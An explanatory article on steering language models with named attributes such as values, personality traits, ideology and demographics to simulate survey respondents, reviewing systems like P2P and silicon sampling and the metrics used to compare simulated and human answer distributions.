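# Steering language models with named attributes such as ideology, values and dispositions

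## What an attribute is and how it changes a model's answer

A large language model continues a given text, called the prompt, which can include a description of the person whose answer the model should give. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents write such descriptions by choosing a named attribute, such as political ideology, risk aversion or trust in science, and giving it a value. They then record how the answers change. Social scientists do this to pilot questionnaires or to approximate the opinions of a population they cannot afford to interview. Engineers do it so that one model can serve users who hold different values. Two alternatives are to describe respondents by demographic facts, such as age and income, or to start with people's own choices and infer the attributes that might explain them.

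### One question, three prompts

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model the same question 100 times: "When scientists give advice on public health, how far do you trust it?" The options are completely, mostly, a little and not at all. With nothing else in the prompt, the model picks "mostly" 97 times and "completely" 3 times. She then adds a line above the question, "You trust scientists a great deal and think they usually get things right," and the model picks "completely" 80 times and "mostly" 20 times. When she replaces that line with "You have little trust in scientists and suspect that whoever pays for a study decides its result," the model picks "a little" 70 times and "not at all" 30 times.

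The attribute here is trust in science, and the profile is the added line that gives it a value. Real profiles usually combine several attributes. The option the model picks on each run is its expressed preference, and the shares of the four options over 100 runs are the response distribution.

*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) defines attributes as interpretable factors that, when varied, are likely to influence which preference a model expresses. The paper calls them control handles because someone sets them from outside to change the output. Its system, P2P, builds many profiles from a store of attributes and combines the resulting answers to imitate a human population.

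If anything, the example overstates how much an unsteered model's answers vary. Wang and colleagues told Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer as an average American adult and drew 300 answers to each question in a Pew Research Center survey about trust in science. They scored the spread of the answers from 0 (every run picks the same option) to 1 (all options come up equally often). The average score was 0.016, while the example's invented split of 97 to 3 would score about 0.10. Repeatedly sampling from one generic prompt is therefore close to asking one respondent 300 times, and any disagreement has to come from the profiles.

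### Why a description changes the answer

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. A profile comes before the answer, so the probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on it. The training data contain many examples of people who distrust scientists and of what they say about vaccines, drug companies and official advice. After a description of such a person, "a little" is therefore more likely to come next than "completely".

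*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as role-play, where the most plausible continuation is the reply we would expect from someone who fits the description. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a more mechanical account, in which training on text produces a map from an agent's state (its beliefs and goals) to the words such an agent would write. A profile supplies part of that state, and the model produces the words. The P2P prompt asks for an answer that reflects the person in the profile and allows only the exact text of one option.

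Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which have been trained only on raw text. The assistants most people use have been trained further. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this further training refines one of the many characters a model can simulate, the helpful Assistant. If they are right, a profile has to displace a strong default character. That would fit with the unsteered answers being nearly unanimous, and would be a reason to expect some profiles to displace it more successfully than others.

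Steering does not require the model to want anything, because researchers measure which option it picks. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying simulator has any preferences or goals of its own, while Marks and colleagues leave open whether there might be sources of agency outside the Assistant character. Wang and colleagues note that social scientists usually treat people's attributes as reflections of preferences they already have, whereas in P2P the attribute comes first and produces the preference that the model expresses.

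A one-line profile also leaves most details about a person unspecified. Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never settles on an object. The chatbot keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones, but if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, the low-trust profile above doesn't specify age, religion or schooling, and each run may fill these in differently. The 70 to 30 split is therefore closer to a spread over the people who could fit the profile than to one person's hesitation.

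There is some direct evidence that a prompt changes a model's answers much more than its internal representation of what is true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to answer as ten historical figures and five period types. They read its internal activations with a probe, a simple classifier that had learned to separate true statements from false ones. The model kept to the character's identity in every test answer, but the probe still largely classified falsehoods the character would have believed, such as Darwin's light-carrying ether, as false.

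The prompts did have some effect. For all fifteen characters, the probe gave a smaller penalty to falsehoods that the character would have endorsed than to matched falsehoods that the character would have rejected. The largest shift in the study came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour leads to broad misbehaviour. It shifted harmful falsehoods by 0.28 on a scale from 0 (a typical false statement) to 1 (a typical true one), compared with 0.05 for period beliefs after fine-tuning on in-character answers.

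Sturgeon and colleagues concede that the probe may track something close to belief, such as coherence. They tested matters of fact, but most survey questions ask for opinions, which have no truth value for a probe to detect. The result therefore applies here only by analogy.

### Facts, dispositions, values and ideology

Attributes fall into roughly four kinds. Demographic facts, such as age, sex, income and region, describe a person's place in society. Dispositions are lasting tendencies in how someone reacts or judges, such as risk aversion or a readiness to trust. Values are the broad goals that someone ranks high or low. Ideology is a connected set of political beliefs, such as conservatism or socialism. These categories overlap (ideology partly summarises values), and P2P's store mixes all four.

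How close an attribute is to the question matters more for judging evidence. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) separates values from norms and attitudes because values hold across situations, while norms and attitudes usually concern a specific action or object. By that test, trust in science is closer to an attitude than to a value, and in the example above it nearly restates the answer. A model that picks "a little" for a person described as having little trust shows that it can follow an instruction. Describing someone who cares above all about tradition and then asking about public-health advice would be more informative, because the model has to work out the connection itself.

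Four theories from psychology supply many of the attributes that researchers use.

The Big Five describes personality on five graded scales: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each person has a position on every scale rather than belonging to a type, so a profile writer can raise one trait without changing the other four.

Schwartz's theory of basic values names ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle in which opposite values conflict. The circle has two dimensions, openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (concern for others). In his account, the trade-off between competing values guides attitudes, so a profile that names one value and leaves out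 its rivals is incomplete.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, traces moral judgement to a few intuitive concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals tend to rely most on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the five more evenly, which links the theory directly to ideology.

Maslow's hierarchy of needs (1943) runs from bodily needs through safety, belonging and esteem to self-actualisation, the wish to become all that one can be. The more basic needs tend to dominate until a person has reasonably met them. A profile can therefore specify which need is pressing, for instance that the respondent worries about the rent each month.

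A prompt can also steer a model by naming a value from Schwartz's list. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) gave a 13-billion-parameter open model 1,000 everyday dialogues to continue. One prompt asked only for a short response, and the other asked for a short response in line with one of the ten values, which it named. A separate classifier then judged whether the value showed in the text. Their score, from 0 to 1, rewards a continuation that gains or keeps the value and penalises one that loses it or never shows it.

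Naming the value raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction rose from 0.39 to 0.85, but conformity only from 0.44 to 0.54. The classifier was mediocre (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.66 out of 1), so the individual figures are imprecise, though the overall gain is large. A more serious problem is that the score for each value measures only that value. According to Schwartz's circle, a push towards power should lower universalism, but this score would not show whether it did.

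### Steering one respondent and matching a population

What would it mean for steering to succeed? Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, offer two definitions that later work leans on. The first concerns a set of attributes A, which may include values, schools of thought or the outlook of a group. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, given an input x and an attribute a in A, it produces a response that faithfully reflects a. "Faithfully reflects" means that the response is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. (Someone still has to decide which attributes belong in A at all.)

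The two halves of that last condition differ in strength. "Mostly" is consistent with high trust in science, but only "completely" comes close to following from it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that different attributes will need different tests. A strict ethical theory may allow only one answer to a dilemma, while a group of people will usually disagree among themselves.

The second definition from Sorensen and colleagues uses a reference population G instead of a single attribute. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the members of G are. They prefer comparing whole distributions to comparing average answers because opinions vary within a group, and a probabilistic model's answers vary too.

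A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose that real people answer the invented question 40% completely, 35% mostly, 15% a little and 10% not at all. The researcher runs her high-trust and low-trust profiles equally often and pools the results, which gives 40%, 10%, 35% and 15% in the same order. Every answer was faithful to its profile, but the pooled results are far from the real ones. Running the profiles in different proportions would not fix this, because only the high-trust profile produces "completely" and "mostly" answers, and it gives four "completely" answers for each "mostly", while real people choose the two almost equally often. She needs other profiles, perhaps one of someone who trusts scientists but has seen them change their minds.

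A model can also match the population without being steerable. One that ignored every profile and picked options at random with probabilities of 40, 35, 15 and 10 percent would match the population exactly on this question.

Sorensen and colleagues warn of a related failure, in which an attribute broad enough to stand for a whole community reduces its members to a stereotype. The failure is hard to see in a single answer, because a stereotyped answer is usually consistent with the attribute. It becomes visible in the distribution of answers, when a thousand simulated conservatives all choose the same option even though real conservatives differ.

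### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The usual yardstick is mean squared error (MSE). For a question with K options, where pₖ is the human share for option k and qₖ the simulated share:

MSE = (1/K) × Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

For the pooled profiles above, the gaps on the four options are 0, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05. Their squares add up to 0.105, and dividing by four gives an MSE of about 0.026. The square root, 0.16, is easier to interpret because it means the simulated shares are typically off by about 16 percentage points. Wang and colleagues compute MSE from the share of each option in the same way. Their generic average American had an MSE of 0.092 on the test questions of the trust-in-science survey, a typical error of about 30 points.

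MSE treats the options as unrelated and equally important. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead compares shares by their ratios, so doubling a rare answer's share counts for more than adding the same number of points to a common one. Earth mover's distance (EMD) accounts for the order of the options by measuring how much of the distribution has to move and how many steps along the scale. In the invented figures below, both simulations move ten points from "completely" to elsewhere on the scale.

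| | Completely | Mostly | A little | Not at all | MSE | JSD | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | | | |
| Simulation A | 30% | 45% | 15% | 10% | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Simulation B | 30% | 35% | 15% | 20% | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.30 |

MSE is the same for both simulations. Simulation B is plainly worse, since it moves a tenth of the public from full trust to none. EMD makes sense only when the answer options have an order, as they do here. For a question such as which party someone would vote for, the number of steps between two answers depends on the arbitrary order in which the questionnaire lists them.

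## How theory-based attributes are organised and turned into profiles

The researcher in the invented example needed better profiles than her high-trust and low-trust pair. She could write more by hand, but she would have little idea how much she had missed. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰ possible 30-token descriptions. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

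Wang and colleagues start from attributes because they see writing prompts freely as an unstructured search, with no parameters to vary, no objective to improve and no rule for deciding what to try next. A list of attributes provides the parameters. P2P's objective is disagreement among its profiles, and its rule is to sample more from the groups of attributes that produce it. A researcher who picks ten attributes and sets each to low, medium or high has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible profiles. She cannot run them all, but she can see which ones she has tried and change one attribute while holding the other nine fixed.

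Named attributes are also readable, so a colleague can look at a profile, see why it might lead to a given answer, and object to it or change it. In their position paper, Sorensen and colleagues likewise expect that modelling different values explicitly would make it clearer where a decision came from.

These arguments support named attributes of any kind. The case for taking the names from social-science theory is that economists, psychologists and political scientists have already found factors that correlate with people's opinions, so a bank based on their work should cover the main sources of disagreement sooner than an improvised list. This is plausible, but theories such as the Big Five gained acceptance by describing people, and nobody designed them as inputs for a language model.

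### P2P's attribute bank

P2P's bank has three levels. The lowest level consists of single attributes, such as risk aversion. Attributes on the same subject form a mode, and modes that serve the same purpose form a template.

| Template | What it holds | Who supplies the attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Core | General demographic facts, such as race, gender and urban or rural residence | Researchers, in advance |
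| Thematic | Modes on economics, politics, culture and history | Researchers, in advance |
| Theoretical | Modes from established frameworks, such as Maslow's hierarchy and the Big Five | Researchers, in advance |
| Freeform (survey) | Factors behind the survey's questions as a set | A model, at the start of a run |
| Freeform (question) | Factors behind one question | A model, during the run |

Wang and colleagues treat the preset templates as a starting point. A user studying vaccination could add a mode on health, delete the one on history or write a new template.

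The mode is the most important level in practice because P2P decides how many profiles to write separately for each mode. It starts with ten profiles for each mode. A trial on the trust-in-science survey stopped there with 110 profiles, which implies eleven modes. The standard run continues to 300 profiles.

P2P groups attributes by subject, which puts neuroticism and political ideology in different modes. It therefore does not routinely draw both for one profile, even though a theory might predict that they interact. It sometimes combines modes, but only when its profiles keep agreeing on a question.

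### Attributes that a model proposes

The preset templates are the same for every survey, so P2P also uses a model, the "attribute learner", to add attributes they miss. At the start of a run, the learner receives all the training questions and lists attributes that are likely to affect the answers. Later, it does the same for individual questions on which nearly all the profiles so far agree. Its instructions suggest demographics, beliefs, values, personality traits and ideological leanings. For individual questions, its instructions are also to avoid generic attributes, and the sample reply in that prompt lists religious affiliation, political ideology and trust in government.

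The learner has access only to the wording of the training questions, not to human answers or the held-out questions, so it cannot fit its attributes to the results Wang and colleagues later use to score the system. P2P keeps the new attributes only for that survey run.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a mixture of theory and data, and their fit to human answers gets worse without it. It also means that the whole is only partly theory-based. On the standard settings, three-quarters of the profiles that P2P writes after the opening round are for questions with too little disagreement. These profiles, about 140 of the 300, all start from attributes that a model proposed after reading a question.

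Such attributes can nearly restate the answer, as trust in science did in the invented example. The profiles will then disagree where they previously agreed. This is the aim of P2P, but the disagreement may show only that the model follows instructions.

### From a draw of attributes to an answer

As an invented example, suppose P2P draws from the Big Five mode in a run on the same survey. It can draw up to ten attributes, and here it draws the five traits plus age, sex, education, region and urban or rural residence.

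P2P passes the ten names to the "endowment model", a language model that writes profiles. Its instructions are to describe people who differ meaningfully on the listed attributes, each with a different combination. For every person, it returns a short identifier and a description of one or two sentences. One entry might have the identifier *rural_cautious_50s_female* and this description: "A 57-year-old woman from rural Kentucky who left school at 18. She likes routine, keeps careful accounts, worries easily and prefers a few close friends to a crowd." This covers nine of the ten attributes but omits agreeableness, which can easily happen when two sentences have to cover ten attributes.

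In the last step, P2P puts this text above a survey question and asks the model which option the person would choose. The model answers "a little". P2P repeats this step for the other questions. The profile and the model that answers under it form one proxy agent. P2P drops any agent with an answer that is missing or does not match an option, then combines the rest.

Wang and colleagues raised the cap on attributes from ten to twenty for the trust-in-science survey and report a minimal effect. The average MSE on held-out questions rose from 0.0087 to 0.0124, but each version was run only three times and results differed widely between runs, so the comparison does not establish whether more attributes help or hurt.

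The procedure is good at producing varied people but poor at isolating the effect of one attribute. P2P draws the attribute names, but the endowment model chooses their levels. The procedure doesn't ensure that high and low openness are balanced or that openness varies independently of age, both of which an experimenter would insist on. The instructions tell the model not to repeat demographic combinations, but they also ask for demographically plausible people, which favours a rural conservative over a rural anarchist. If the finished profiles tend to pair low openness with old age, nobody can tell from the answers which of the two influenced them.

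Sorensen and colleagues' definition allows for bundles like this, because a model can be steered towards a set of attributes. They also note that evaluators may sometimes need to test attributes in conjunction. The answer "a little" may well be faithful to the woman from Kentucky as a whole, but it gives no information about openness alone.

In most of the experiments, the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, proposes the attributes, writes the profiles and answers the survey. If it exaggerates how much rural people distrust scientists, it can do so both when it writes the profile and when it answers.

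### Demographic words without demographic data

Half of the attributes in the invented draw were demographic, which P2P's design makes likely. The thematic and theoretical templates inherit the core template's demographic attributes, and Wang and colleagues say this grounds the profiles. If the Big Five mode lists only its five traits, at least half of the attributes in a full draw of ten must come from elsewhere.

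The writing instructions also introduce demographics by requiring the endowment model to cover a wide range of age, gender, race, education, region and political ideology, whatever attributes P2P draws. The sample identifier, *urban_liberal_30s_female*, combines three demographic facts with an ideology. A profile from the Big Five mode can therefore mention the respondent's politics even though P2P never drew that attribute. For the World Values Survey, an international survey programme, Wang and colleagues also told the endowment model whether the respondents lived in the United States, Great Britain or Hong Kong.

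P2P needs no real person's details and no statistics on a population's age or income, which is an advantage where such data are sensitive or unavailable. Wang and colleagues also propose the system as a "zero-demographic benchmark". They treat its score as a measure of how much of a population's answers a method can recover without demographic or private information, and as a baseline that any method using such information should beat.

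The name describes the input data accurately, but not the prompts. A model given "57", "rural" and "left school at 18" can draw on whatever its training text contains about the opinions of such people. When P2P later weights its agents to match the survey, it can favour the demographic types whose answers fit. Some of P2P's success may therefore come from demographic patterns the model had already learned, and such a score cannot show how well a method would do without them.

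Wang and colleagues explicitly define attributes broadly, so that a profile covers both who someone is and how that person weighs options. Including the inherited facts is sensible because they leave the model less to fill in, which may make the agents more consistent.

The drawback is that the theoretical attributes are never tested alone. The ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a system) vary the freeform templates, the number of attributes, the number of profiles, the model and the regression that sets the agents' weights, but none removes the core attributes. P2P measures how much the profiles from each mode disagree, but politics and Big Five profiles both include demographics, so a high score for the Big Five mode is not clearly due to the Big Five.

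The main comparison with other methods does not separate them either, because every method in it puts demographic words in its prompts. One baseline gives a model only the survey's topic and an instruction to generate demographically diverse people. The other uses ready-made personas derived from US census data.

A direct test would be to run the same survey with core attributes only, with theoretical attributes only and with both, removing the standing instruction about demographics from the writing prompt in the theory-only version. Each run would cost about a dollar. If the core attributes did as well alone as with the theory added, the theory would be making the profiles easier to read but not improving the fit.

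### A circle of values and a catalogue of them

P2P organises its attribute bank as a tree. The tree shows which attributes belong together but not which ones conflict. Schwartz's circle of values shows both, so a profile writer who sets tradition high has a reason to set self-direction and stimulation low.

Taking the circle literally would also reduce the number of profiles to search from 59,049 (ten values at three levels each) to nine (two dimensions at three levels each). But none of those nine could describe someone who ranks tradition and stimulation equally high, as some people surely do. The ten broad values also leave out much that P2P's bank can hold, including income, risk aversion and trust in a particular institution.

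Abbo and Belpaeme used Schwartz's list of values but not its circular arrangement, because they scored only the value that each prompt named. Their classifier can distinguish text that opposes a value from neutral text, but they merged the two categories and so discarded evidence of conflict between values. Scoring every continuation for all ten values would produce a ten-by-ten table showing whether the model's text reflects the circular arrangement.

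A bank could hold thousands of values instead of ten. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) started with 31,000 situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgement. They had GPT-4 list the values (goods that people pursue), rights (claims that people have against others) and duties (obligations that people owe) that bear on each situation, and label each one as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on the context. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

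The catalogue has 218,000 entries, about seven per situation. Many repeat across situations, and the distinct entries are about 4,200 values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties.

Each entry in the catalogue has a direction, so a researcher can look up which way a value should shift the model's answers, then name that value in a prompt and check whether the answers moved that way. P2P's bank doesn't record which answer an attribute should favour, so the researcher has to supply that expectation herself.

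Sorensen, Jiang and their co-authors also used the catalogue to train a smaller model, Kaleido, which scores how relevant a value v is to an action a, written R(v|a), and whether it supports or opposes the action, written V(v|a). Adding up the products gives an overall verdict:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

In a simplified example with invented scores, support is positive and opposition is negative. Honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a direction of −0.8, and the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a direction of +0.9. The products are −0.72 and +0.72, which add up to a verdict of zero on the lie. A user who does not want honesty to count can set its weight to zero, which changes the verdict to +0.72. Setting weights is also a way to steer, but it acts on a sum, so anyone can see how much each value contributed. Sorensen's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic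 Alignment of Language Models*, accordingly presents the work in a chapter on steering to values written as free text.

The formula uses Kaleido's relevance scores as weights, but these scores matched human judgements only weakly. When Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers check the main version of the model, the crowdworkers accepted 92% of its labels for support and opposition. Its relevance scores, however, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the share of people who found a value relevant.

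The catalogue ties values to situations but doesn't record who holds them, how strongly, or which ones tend to go together in one person. A researcher who wanted profiles would have to assemble them from more than 21,000 items, some of which overlap heavily. In one example about driving at the maximum speed, Kaleido lists rule-following and law-abiding behaviour as separate values. The catalogue would be more useful for checking profiles than for building them.

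### Deciding what a bank may contain

Each of these arrangements leaves something out, and someone has to choose what. Sorensen and colleagues argue that steering in general requires developers to decide which attributes are acceptable, and that their selection can be subjective or arbitrary. Developers may want to disallow some attributes, such as hate speech.

In P2P, both people and models affect which attributes are used. Wang and colleagues chose the preset modes. None of their ablations replaces one theory with another, so the Big Five's place in the bank is a reasonable convention rather than a finding. Users can then change the bank. During a run, the attribute learner proposes more attributes, which the published algorithm adds without human review. The endowment model may also act as a filter if its developers trained it to avoid writing hateful characters.

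Sorensen and colleagues had GPT-4 make the first selection of entries for the catalogue, then checked it. All three annotators approved 91% of the entries in a sample of a tenth of the data. Annotators suggested a missing value, right or duty only 0.35% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because people who have just read a sensible list may not notice what it omits. As a better check, the team extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found all but one of them in the catalogue.

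The team also studied whose values the catalogue represents. They recruited 613 people, making an effort to reach marginalised groups, and asked them whether they agreed with 683 entries across 100 situations. They found no significant differences between groups, but every respondent lived in the United States. The team warns that GPT-4 may have supplied mainly the values of majorities.

How much to disallow depends on what the bank is for. An engineer steering a public chatbot loses little by leaving out racial hatred, but a social scientist who wants to reproduce a population's answers may need to include it. If 8% of that population holds openly racist views and the bank has no attribute that leads to them, the simulated population will look more tolerant than the real one.

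Sorensen and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that a model which matches a population will also repeat its harmful opinions in proportion. They suggest that limiting which answers count as reasonable might help. Such a limit seems right for a product, but in survey research it would introduce a measurement error. A research bank should therefore include more attributes than a product's bank. Its makers should also publish what they removed, because the simulated answers alone don't show whether a view is absent because it is rare or because the bank had no attribute to produce it.

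## The case for describing people by their demographics

The woman from rural Kentucky in the last example corresponds to no actual person, and neither does any other P2P profile. The main rival approach gives each simulated respondent the recorded facts of a real or typical one. The argument for it is that a survey is about real groups, such as pensioners or people without degrees, and that a census already records how large each group is. A researcher can therefore simulate the groups separately and add them up in their true proportions:

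q = Σ w_g × q_g

Here w_g is group g's share of the population, and q_g is the share of its simulated members who pick a given option. The weights come from outside the model, so the method needs no human answers to the survey it simulates, whereas P2P fits its weights to the population's answers to other questions in the same survey.

The researcher can also check the result group by group, which matters because errors can cancel in a national total. Suppose that 30% of a population have degrees, and that 50% of graduates but only 20% of everyone else trust scientists completely. The national figure is 29%. A simulation in which 64% of graduates and 14% of the rest choose "completely" also gives 29%, but the gap between the groups is 50 points instead of 30. Comparing each simulated group with the same group in the survey reveals the error. Researchers can't run this check on simulated people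 of low openness unless the survey measured openness, and few opinion surveys do.

Group labels carry some information about opinions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites a study by C. Wang that simulated answers to the European Social Survey. Adding the respondent's country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

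### From vote choice to two-hour interviews

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the approach its first extensive test and named it "silicon sampling". They turned up to ten answers from each respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They counted a Republican vote if GPT-3 gave the Republican candidate a probability above one half.

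These votes matched people's reported votes in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, with correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it can't have learned the 2020 pattern from reports of that election.

But the backstories were only partly demographic. Besides race, gender, age and state, most gave the person's party, ideology, interest in politics, church attendance and feelings about the flag. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans but only 53% to 62% among pure independents, for whom random guessing would be right about half the time. Telling a model that someone is a strong Republican and then asking how he voted is similar to the trust-in-science example, in which the profile nearly restated the answer. When the team removed parts of the backstory, party predicted the vote better than ideology did. With both removed, the other eight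 elements together still predicted the vote better than any one of them alone.

Argyle and colleagues claim only that simulated respondents match real people as groups, not individually. In a harder test, they gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's answers and asked for the twelfth, then compared how strongly each pair of answers was related in the real and simulated data. With strength measured from 0 to 1, the average difference was −0.026. This is small, but positive and negative differences cancel in the average.

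The next large test covered many more topics and had less encouraging results. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 Pew survey questions and the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They tested steering on 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They used three kinds of prompt to tell the model which group to represent: its answer to an earlier survey question, a short autobiographical statement, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group.

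The score is 1 minus the ratio of the earth mover's distance to its largest possible value. On a four-option question, a score of 0.66 means the model's answers would have to move about one full step on average to match the human ones. Without steering, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 for very conservative Americans and 0.721 for liberals across the whole question set. Steering brought most models somewhat closer to the target group, but it tended to help all groups by a similar factor, so the gaps between them remained. The scoring was also generous, because for each question the team kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the human answers. The models are now several generations old.

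In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 personas to serve as a varied population of test users for chatbots. They sampled records of real people from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and had GPT-4 discard inconsistent combinations, about 8.5% of the total. They then drew Big Five traits from published probabilities, added core values and mannerisms from a hand-made list, and had GPT-4 write the open-ended details.

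To check the role-play, they asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas, one each. The kappa between GPT-4's choices and theirs was mostly 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that GPT-4 and the participants portrayed the personas similarly, but both could be relying on the same stereotype, since the check didn't include real people who fit the descriptions.

Wang and colleagues' demographic baseline, 300 profiles drawn at random from a PERSONA set of 1,000, matches human answers less well than P2P does. The profiles also contain personality traits and values, which is another reason the comparison cannot separate demographics from dispositions.

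In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer speak with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and repeated it two weeks later. A revised version of the study gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one kind of information about a person and has it predict that person's answers to 150 core questions.

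| What the prediction uses | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer to each question, with no model | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts, including political orientation | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
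| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview adds nine points to the demographic profile. Demographic profiles also barely beat giving everyone the same answer, which is a bigger problem for the demographic approach. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the interview agents reached 85% of participants' consistency with themselves. That figure can look more impressive than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75% by the same measure.

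Group-level results look better. The European paper also reports how often simulations get the direction of a difference between groups right. A model that gave every group the same answer would score 50%, because the paper counts predicting no difference as half right. The paper's own system scored 84.3%, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 82.9% and 80.9% after seeing a few examples, and a statistical model built on demographics scored 76.8%. Newer models still make errors, though. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of running silicon samples on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found that both diverged meaningfully from human samples.

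### Too little variety within groups, too much between them

Bisbee and colleagues raised the best-known objection in 2024. In Suchecki and Florès's summary, synthetic answers vary too little and change with the wording of the prompt and the date of the run. Park and colleagues also find too little variety in their demographic simulations, where the standard deviation of the answers is 0.70 times that of human answers. This lack of variety depends on the model, however, and the older GPT-4o showed little of it in the same test.

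A related objection is that a group label produces a stereotype. Suchecki and Florès cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), a different team from P2P's, who found that language models misrepresent identity groups and flatten the differences within them. One likely reason is that outsiders write much of the text that names a group. A 70-year-old widow writing about her garden seldom begins with her age and marital status, while an article about elderly widows states both. The label may therefore lead a model to imitate what outsiders write about the group more than what its members write.

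Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The model usually put nearly all its probability on one option, and on contentious topics its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates. Comparing only the most common answers would have made it seem highly representative of Democrats, even though it didn't reproduce the disagreement among them.

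Stereotypes also exaggerate how much groups differ. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology is 0.26. In their demographic simulations, which include the person's politics in the description, it is 0.57. A political scientist who relied on the simulations would conclude that Americans are far more ideologically consistent than they are.

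### Richer biographies, interviews and fine-tuning

Defenders of demographic descriptions can reply that a few facts are too little to describe anyone, and that a fuller biography would reduce stereotyping. *Synthia* (2025), for example, bases its personas on social media data and then matches them to the demographic make-up of a survey's respondents.

But a longer biography doesn't necessarily contain more evidence about a person. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) arranges profiles in tiers. The barest contains only facts sampled from the census, later ones add items such as income and then political affiliation, and the fullest is a free-form description written by a model. At each step, the model supplies more of the content. If it associates rural people with distrust, a longer description has more places for that stereotype to appear.

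Even authentic detail may not help if there is little of it. Simulations based on the paragraphs that Park's participants wrote about themselves did no better than those based on demographics. They agreed with a purely demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers together agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic prediction.

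The gain seems to come from information about the person that bears on the question. Survey answers work as well as interviews, so conversation has no special advantage. A random fifth of each interview still gives 67.1% accuracy, and bullet-point summaries, which remove the person's way of speaking, give 68.7%. Some of the gain is simple retrieval, since the answer to about one question in ten appears in the interviews. For about four in ten, the interviews provide a basis for inferring the answer.

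Rich self-reports also reduce the distortions without removing them. The standard deviation rises from 0.70 to 0.87 times the human value, and the correlation between attitudes and ideology falls from 0.57 to 0.38. The self-reports did not improve predictions of what people chose in economic games with real money. Suchecki and Florès also cite Peng and colleagues, who built detailed simulations of individuals for 19 preregistered studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between the simulations and the people they represented.

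The remaining defense of demographic descriptions is that models might predict better from them after fine-tuning on survey data. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers and tested it on others. The trained model scored 62.2% when given only demographics and 75.2% when given interviews and survey answers. Without training, it scored 69.0% with the same interviews and survey answers. Fine-tuning therefore helps a model use detailed information about a person, but it adds little when the model has only a demographic profile, at least for predicting individuals. Models that other teams trained to predict whole response distributions are discussed later, with P2P's results.

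### Does naming a value avoid the caricature?

If group labels invite stereotypes, describing people by their values or dispositions might avoid them. Describing someone as caring about tradition makes no claim about pensioners or Mormons. Some evidence also suggests that attitudes are more useful than demographics. Suchecki and Florès report that Sen and colleagues (2026) simulated vote choice in the 2024 US election and got the strongest and most consistent improvement from adding attitudinal variables, such as party and ideology. But these variables, like Argyle's backstories, are very close to the question being asked.

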